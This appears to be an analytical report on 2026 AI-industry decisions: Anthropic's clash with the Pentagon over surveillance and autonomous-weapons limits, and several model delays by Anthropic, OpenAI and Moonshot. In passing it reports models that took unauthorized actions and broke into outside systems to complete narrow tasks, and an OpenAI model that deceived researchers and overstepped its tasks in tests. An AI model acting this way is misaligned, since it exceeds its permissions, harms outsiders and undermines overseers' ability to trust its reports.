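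Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that he wanted democracies to use AI for their defence, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand.

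The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

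### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, which later disagreed. It filed in both because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of them.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
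| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, by 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Effect | Cancels that designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Leaves the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them |
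| Next step | The government's appeal was still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

The different definitions explain most of the conflict. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, while Katsas found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

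Anthropic's victory in August did not settle the dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November, and its page on the California case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, records the government's appeal. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear the Washington case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

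### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's main argument is that it is undemocratic for a supplier to forbid something the law allows, because a private company is then making part of the country's military policy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Katsas accepted a version of this argument, concluding that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

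The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the executive's questioning made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic replied that it has no remote switch. Katsas answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use old versions forever.

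Judge Lin thought there was almost no evidence to support the fear of sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that he did not object to the operation in question. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

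These facts do not answer the argument about democracy. A better answer is that Anthropic claimed no say over what the military did with other companies' models, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who sides with the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a supplier that stays in critical systems while keeping control over lawful uses.

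The strength of that answer depends on what other suppliers do. If every capable developer refused autonomous weapons, companies would indeed be setting military policy collectively. But Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation. That leaves little of the freedom to decline that Thayer defends.

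### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused, and OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes the clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes". But OpenAI says it has three red lines, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. According to CDO Magazine (2026), intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract.

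OpenAI defended these terms as stronger than Anthropic's because its red lines are "more enforceable", a claim quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. Its models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them in a drone. OpenAI operates and can update the filters around them, and employees with security clearances stay involved.

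This defence has some merit, because OpenAI has some ability to watch what the Pentagon does, whereas Anthropic had a firmer rule but no way of knowing whether the Pentagon followed it. But a filter can enforce only what the contract forbids. For example, an agency might lawfully buy the location records of 50 million Americans and want a model to work out who attends which protests. Anthropic's old terms would have ruled that out as mass surveillance. Under a clause that permits all lawful purposes, OpenAI might have to argue that the project was unlawful or that another part of the agreement excluded it.

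OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's fears about Anthropic. A supplier that runs and updates filters around a model can more easily interrupt an operation than one that hands over a model and cannot change it afterward. The Pentagon could reply that it trusts suppliers that accept its authority over lawful use, in which case the disagreement would be much more about authority than about the technology.

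OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It did not make its own agreement depend on that.

### What staff did at each company

No public record shows Anthropic's employees threatening to leave if Amodei gave in. He may not have needed a threat, because a chief executive who has hired people for their concern about AI can guess how they would react. In a February 27 memo to staff, which the press later obtained, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said Anthropic had held its red lines "with integrity". He evidently expected his employees to approve. But he wrote the memo after the refusal, so it is weak evidence that employees caused the refusal.

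At OpenAI, critics got some of the wording changed but did not stop the deal. Within days the company added more explicit language against surveillance of Americans, and Sam Altman admitted that he had rushed the announcement. Users and outside commentators complained at the same time as staff, so we cannot tell how much of the change was due to employees. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned soon afterwards and said surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation.

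Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic on the day it sued. In her August order, Lin cites a brief from 38 people at major AI companies who warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks. These employees were trying to influence the courts, and both companies had already made their decisions.

### Trustees and directors

Lin mentions no trustee or outside director in her account of the negotiations. From Anthropic, she names only Amodei, who is a director, and Sarah Heck, the head of policy. Directors may well have discussed the ultimatum in private, and they evidently did not overrule Amodei. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had less power then, because its appointees were not yet a majority of the board.

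Anthropic's structure could have helped Amodei hold his position even if no one invoked it. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so both had reasons to want a settlement. Neither could dismiss Amodei, since outside investors elected only one director. A chief executive that investors could replace might have given way, or never have let the dispute reach a deadline. But there is no evidence that any investor tried to change Amodei's mind, so this protection may have made no difference.

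OpenAI's mission guardian has no documented role in the company's Pentagon agreement either. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, but a contract that puts existing models to a new use may not involve a release. A government can also override a guardian. If Hegseth had invoked the Defense Production Act and the courts had upheld his decision, Anthropic's trustees could not have changed what the Pentagon received, even by replacing the company's whole management.

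### What yielding would have cost

Anthropic's two limits were promises that would have been hard to break, because they were specific and, by February, everyone following the dispute knew about them. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" against such abuses in a January essay and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. If he had signed on February 27, the news would have spread worldwide that evening. That same week, Anthropic had also withdrawn its promise to pause training, so its critics could have pointed to two retreats.

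Refusing was expensive too. The $200 million agreement was small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 26 hours, although it was smaller in February. The threatened penalties were far larger. Suppose Amodei saw a 30% chance that the government would carry out its threat, costing Anthropic $3 billion. Adding the certain loss of the agreement brings the expected cost of refusing to $1.1 billion. On purely commercial grounds, he should have refused only if yielding would have cost Anthropic more than that through lost staff, customers and trust.

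The dates suggest that publicity was not his only reason. Anthropic had already refused to drop the two limits when Amodei and Michael began trading emails in December, and the press coverage that Lin describes started in January. At first, the company could have dropped the limits quietly and lost little. Concern for its reputation better explains why it held firm at the deadline than why it first took the position.

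### Customers after the refusal

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

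We should treat that forecast with some caution, because a company asking a court for urgent help has to show serious harm. Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Both statements can be true, since a few large defence contractors might account for a lot of revenue. In April, the judges in Washington described the risk as "relatively contained". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September the company was saying the designation had already cost it billions.

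Total sales still rose by 45% in the third quarter, so the dispute did not cripple Anthropic. But if the company lost $2 billion of defence-related business in a year when better coding models brought in $30 billion, the loss would not show in the totals.

Lin also suspended most of the penalties after about a month, so nobody found out what the full ban would have done. The surviving designation could still drive customers away. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend advised in April that contractors could use Claude for anything except certain Pentagon work. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor might find it simpler to drop Claude than to prove that no engineer on a military project had used it.

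Consumers, by contrast, moved toward Anthropic. On February 28 Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before. Some of these people were protecting themselves, because mass surveillance of Americans would include them. Others apparently cared about people an autonomous weapon might kill, though software buyers rarely pay to protect others. But switching between free apps costs nothing, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

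Writing in MedCity News, the marketing researcher Deepak Sirdeshmukh argues that customers rarely know a company's purpose, let alone buy because of it. He thinks Anthropic's stance could split its market along political lines. The rush to download Claude shows that many people can learn about a company's purpose in a weekend if a president attacks it, but not that they will still care a year later. Sirdeshmukh also observes that when one company refuses a customer, the customer will find another supplier, as the Pentagon did.

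### Conviction and corporate form

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA uses the dispute to argue that corporate structure matters less than the person in charge. According to the paper's abstract, which LexBlog published, Anthropic had a leader prepared to risk the company and resisted the government, even though its structure was thinner than that of OpenAI, which had the most elaborate mission governance of any leading AI company and did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

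Part of Goldblatt's explanation is that OpenAI used a legal form designed for the opposite purpose. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation to protect directors of ordinary businesses who give up profit for the public good. At OpenAI, which began as a charity, the same protection now covers directors who move away from the mission towards profit. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which Goldblatt thinks are the ones a company with a mission most needs to police. He adds that steady commercial pressure may never trigger a formal check.

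His account of what structure cannot do is convincing, and the silence of the guardians at both companies supports it. But the two companies he compares differed in more than their leaders. Anthropic already had an agreement with limits it had defended for months, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would have meant a public retreat. OpenAI was negotiating new terms and could present whatever it obtained as an achievement. It also signed after seeing what the government did to a company that refused. If Altman had been in Amodei's position, he would have had more to lose by agreeing, and he might have refused.

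The effects of conviction and company structure are also hard to separate at Anthropic. The founders who refused the Pentagon had designed a company in which investors could not easily remove them. Their convictions may explain both the structure and the refusal, in which case the structure had no effect of its own. Or the structure may have let Amodei act on convictions that would have gotten him fired elsewhere.

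Anthropic told the court that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei might have refused to remove them even without a mission in the charter. But the mission could still have contributed earlier, by attracting the colleagues and investors who made refusal a reasonable choice for him.

### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose refusing the Pentagon costs a company $1.1 billion. Its leaders value acting on their conscience at $1.5 billion and the trust they would lose by yielding at another $1.2 billion, so either reason alone would be enough for the company to refuse. At a second company facing the same cost, leaders value each at $600 million, so the company refuses only because it has both reasons. An outsider who sees only the refusals cannot tell which company needed both.

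A cautious software company with no safety mission might also have refused to let its model run autonomous weapons, because customers would hear about it if one killed the wrong people. Commercial caution would explain the limit on weapons much better than the limit on surveillance, because surveillance can violate people's rights even when it works as intended.

Anthropic's concessions are more informative than its refusal. The company gave up most of its restrictions and kept two, so it was willing to compromise, but not to accept everything the Pentagon wanted. If its emails about the abandoned limits became public, they might show whether it judged those uses less harmful or just less likely to embarrass it.

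### Refusing a customer and delaying a model

A company that refuses a customer may still rush its next model. The two limits cost Anthropic money but did not delay its releases. A delay would also help rivals catch up or move ahead, and Anthropic's leaders believe that staying at the frontier helps them make AI safer. They could therefore give up $1 billion to keep a limit on surveillance, yet refuse to delay a model by a month even if that cost half as much, without contradicting themselves.

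Refusing the Pentagon and delaying a release would also draw support from different people. An engineer who thinks fears of runaway AI are exaggerated may still object strongly to mass surveillance. She would back Amodei against the Pentagon but argue against a delay that lowered the value of her shares, so she could disagree about almost every release with colleagues who shared her view of the Pentagon dispute.

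Testing also requires work that a usage limit does not. Anthropic could keep its two limits by leaving a few sentences in a contract, even if it didn't know whether the Pentagon obeyed them. To find out whether a new model deceives its testers, a company has to give skilled people time and computers, then act on results the public may never see.

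## Why did AI companies delay or withhold models in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays or lost sales in 2026 because they thought a model or its safeguards were not safe enough. They held models back at several stages of development. A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous amount of text. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and software scores the results. Employees usually work with the model before customers can buy it.

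| Decision | What the company held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos, spring | General release | Until June for Fable 5, a Mythos-class model; Mythos itself stayed restricted | Skill at finding flaws in software |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Some hacking tests and reinforcement learning | Up to several weeks, longer for some training | Models had broken into outside systems |
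| OpenAI's August pause | Some model development | Not disclosed, but GPT-6 Astra launched within about a month | Possible "Critical" hacking ability, and the attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | An October launch | OpenAI shelved it and launched a successor in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Cyberattack material in the training data | No known delay | Misuse by hackers |
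| Anthropic's next model, November | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Theft of the model, and alignment |

### Mythos and the trustees

Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave it to selected partners to find and close vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Particle News reports that Anthropic also offered restricted access to European governments and the EU's cybersecurity agency. On June 2 the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026). A week later it was selling Fable 5 to ordinary customers.

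The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Bilanz adapted, that Anthropic's trustees encouraged the company to limit the release. This is the only decision in the table in which a mission guardian is reported to have taken part. The executives had reason to listen, since directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board that April. But the encouragement could have changed the decision only if the executives were undecided or leaning toward a wider release, and nobody has reported what they thought beforehand.

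A company without a safety mission might have restricted Mythos too. Hackers would have attacked many of Anthropic's own customers, so more of the harm would have fallen back on the company than with a biological weapon. Victims could also have sued. A large model takes a lot of computing power to run, and a company short of chips can serve a few hundred partners more easily than the whole market. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for its developer.

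Anthropic's choice of partners is some evidence of a safety motive. A chip shortage would explain why few organisations got Mythos, but a company rationing it for profit would have started with the highest-paying customers, and those probably wouldn't include the water suppliers that got access. The restriction may not have cost Anthropic much revenue, though. When Fable 5 went on sale, businesses spent far more on Anthropic's older and cheaper Opus 4.8.

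### Two pauses after the summer's break-ins

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was pausing some model work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Of the decisions in the table, this one is best predicted by a written promise, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. Sam Altman cited the promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

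But the attack would have put pressure on any company. Gizmodo describes subsequent calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch". OpenAI also lost little time. By September 19 it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

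On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some work, although days before OpenAI's announcement it had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. After three incidents it made public in July, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that was still on hold (OODA Loop). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy while product teams stopped developing new features.

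Publicity doesn't explain these pauses well, because Anthropic didn't announce them for weeks, even though doing so would have made it look careful. But a safety mission isn't needed to explain them either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the underlying problem to a failure of operational security and to models that were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Any company whose software had broken into other people's computers would want to stop the tests until it had fixed the problem.

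OpenAI looked like the more cautious company that week. It warned customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic advertised new versions of Fable and Mythos that intervened less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures of 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer per session for some users doing cybersecurity work. These figures do not show whether Anthropic removed only false alarms, which would have left the public no less protected.

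### The model OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of a company refusing to sell a finished model is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived researchers and overstepped its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer than planned for a new flagship.

OpenAI has not said what delaying GPT-6.1 Astra cost. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and in late October it launched the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) lists among that day's news. So the company lost only the extra revenue GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned over its existing models for a few weeks.

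Pressure from customers best predicts the decision, since businesses do not want agents that lie about what they have done. Liability was also a reason not to release the model. Tort law makes a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and a test report showing that the model deceived people would be awkward evidence if OpenAI had released it. Two months after Hugging Face, a purely commercial OpenAI might well have made the same decision.

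There is less evidence for the other channels. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, so safety staff still had some standing at the company, but we don't know whether anyone senior had wanted to launch. OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a threshold in its framework. At a trial that ended in May, Zico Kolter had testified about two requests for delays, so neither request can have concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. No account of the September decision mentions his committee.

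### A comparison without a safety mission

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that was not founded to make AI safe, removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse before releasing the model on October 23. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

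Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 19% of the tasks, instead of the 9.5% it would have failed without this sacrifice. It still beat its predecessor by 48 points, about five-sixths of the 57.5-point improvement it could have made, so it was far more useful to a hacker than the earlier model.

Moonshot had a practical reason to work on the training data. On November 4, it published the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned (Sebastian Raschka gives the date in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without Moonshot's filters, so the company could not rely on blocking bad requests later. It may also have worried about Chinese regulators, foreign bans or headlines about an attack that used Kimi. Few of its customers would have asked for the change, and those who test their own defences would have preferred a model that was better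 at hacking.

Moonshot, which has no safety mission, gave up some product quality, largely for the benefit of outsiders. We should therefore credit the missions of Anthropic and OpenAI only with care beyond what Moonshot showed. This is not a high standard, because Moonshot's sacrifice was modest and, as far as anyone knows, caused no delay.

Anthropic's defenders could reply that Moonshot was following practices that companies with missions had started. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way such practices spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Dario Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down why, and he says they almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise the practice mainly to get the job (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Nobody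 has shown that this effect reached Moonshot.

### Six weeks without pretraining

In the same essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

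He described two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). He gave no length for either. The pause in releases could cost more than the pretraining delay, because it affects models that Anthropic could already be selling.

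Anthropic's other research continued during the pretraining delay. Nolan reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving good engineers indefinitely may be a larger sacrifice than the delay, since it also slows work on every later model.

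In his passage on the delay, Amodei wrote of what "we" decided and did not mention the trustees, the board or the Responsible Scaling Policy, so there is no visible sign that any of them forced the decision. Support from his staff may have made the decision easier. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. Anthropic said some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed. But the letter emphasised how hard it is for one company to slow down alone, so it is better evidence of support for a joint slowdown than for a unilateral one.

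The cost in sales will depend on when the model would otherwise have launched. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter. If a six-week delay cost it 5% of its revenue over that period, it would lose around $380 million, which it could easily afford. The cost would be far higher if a rival used those weeks to win customers who never came back.

### The delay in the prospectus

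In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic did not name the model or say when the delay happened.

This is probably the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. Both accounts give the same stage and main reason, and a six-week delay is consistent with one of more than a month. News accounts of his essay mention no earlier delay to pretraining, although he was listing costly decisions and had good reason to include one. The main evidence against this reading is that Anthropic wrote in October as though it had already delayed the model, while Amodei dated the postponement from November. Anthropic could have written that way if it had already made the decision in October, but the documents do not settle the matter.

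If there was only one delay, Anthropic decided on it before its shares were listed, before *The MisAnthropic Statement* and before protesters gathered outside its offices, so none of these can have caused it. They could still have affected how prominently Amodei announced it. If there were two delays, Anthropic postponed pretraining twice, which would be stronger evidence of a habit.

The reported reasons also differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes only protection against theft, while Radar Digital also mentions intellectual property. Amodei also cited alignment. A purely commercial company would spend heavily to stop a rival from stealing its most valuable product, so the reason Anthropic gave investors can be explained without a safety mission. The alignment work is harder to explain by commercial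 motives alone, although customers want some of it too.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They had fallen below the $83 offer price a week earlier, so Amodei had a reason to want good publicity. But if the delay had been in the prospectus since October, the market had already known about it for a month. The code-breaking rumours more likely caused the jump.

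### Why six weeks may slow AI by two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will barely slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will push the arrival back by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which AI systems gradually take over the research that produces their successors. The forecasters model a pause in pretraining while research and development continue. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

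A simpler calculation shows how a 42-day delay can set a company back by far less than 42 days. Researchers keep improving their methods while pretraining is delayed, so the model that starts in January benefits from six more weeks of ideas. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers in the meantime. If that help would have made research 6% faster, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days. The loss is larger if new models speed up research by more than that. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason.

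Lifland expects another of Amodei's measures to have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over its research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The waiting period has a larger effect than the pretraining delay because it applies to every new model instead of only once.

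The figure of two or three days measures speed, but Anthropic's main aims were security and alignment. The delay could do a lot of good without slowing anyone down if the company uses the six weeks to close a gap through which a foreign government could have stolen the model. If it closes no such gap and learns nothing about alignment, the public gets little beyond those two or three days.

### Slowing down alone

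Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but other measures to pace AI development had to apply across the industry. He also thought the core of Anthropic's business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

Five weeks later Amodei announced a delay that no rival had matched and a waiting period for that kind of research. This went further than Mowshowitz's reading suggested, but it wasn't a reversal, because the prospectus included a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone and Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic seems willing to delay a particular model for a limited time, but not to let its rivals get well ahead.

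The timing fits that description. In September, with OpenAI's Astra selling well, Anthropic was reportedly considering a new launch only days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. The political scientist David Karpf complained that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). By November, Anthropic had less to lose from a delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems, and he thought that Chinese companies were falling behind. The model of durability also predicts that a company will delay more readily when rivals are less of a threat.

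The federal government did not consistently push for or against restraint. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that the White House resisted the September call for a slowdown, but Amodei writes that a White House accord also advocated placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Many voters then turned against AI in the midterm elections, and House Democrats had promised to make regulating it a priority. Amodei's essay was partly a proposal for legislation, and a company that hopes to influence a law has good reason to show that it already follows the rules it wants.

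### How to tell the explanations apart

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the pretraining delay was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent November and December on their later training anyway, in which case it gave up nothing by delaying. Jacob Young replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause, which is plausible if enough employees know the training schedule.

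The schedule would settle whether Anthropic really delayed. If it had reserved chips for a November start and then used them for something else, the delay was real. Other records and a longer series of decisions would help assess the other explanations.

| Explanation | Internal records that would support it | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited computing capacity | No chips free on the planned date | Delays end when new chips arrive |
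| Liability | Lawyers estimate damages before leaders decide | Delays follow incidents whose victims can sue |
| Government pressure | Officials ask for the delay, or leaders discuss a coming law | Caution rises and falls with the threat of regulation |
| Security needs | Staff find a way for thieves to copy the weights | The company delays over theft but not over harm to outsiders |
| Publicity | Communications staff choose the date or length | The company announces almost every delay |
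| Safety mission | Leaders accept a forecast loss to protect outsiders | Delays continue when a rival is ahead and no customer or law requires them |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same decision, so the most useful record would be of a disagreement. If some executives had wanted to start in November, the minutes would show who opposed them and what changed their minds, such as a resignation threat, a trustee's call, a promise in the safety framework or a large customer's complaint.

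Outsiders who can't see a company's minutes can still learn whether its safety mission is effective from the decisions it makes under pressure from rivals. Suppose a company with an effective mission delays 60% of the models that worry its testers, whatever its rivals are doing. A company without one also delays 60% when no rival is close, but only 10% when one is. If an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, a delay when no rival is close doesn't change her estimate, because both kinds delay equally often then. One delay with a rival close raises the probability of an effective mission to 86%, and a second raises it to 97%.

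She would also need to know how many worrying models the company released on time. The press reports delays, but a company rarely announces that it released a model despite its testers' doubts. Four delays would be impressive out of five such cases, but not out of 50.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic's January deadline could come closer to that kind of pacing. Amodei has said the delay will continue if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress, and evaluators from METR and other organisations now have employee-like access to its models. If Anthropic published the standard it wants to meet and let those evaluators report on whether it had done so, outsiders could tell whether training resumed because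 the work was finished or because a rival was catching up.
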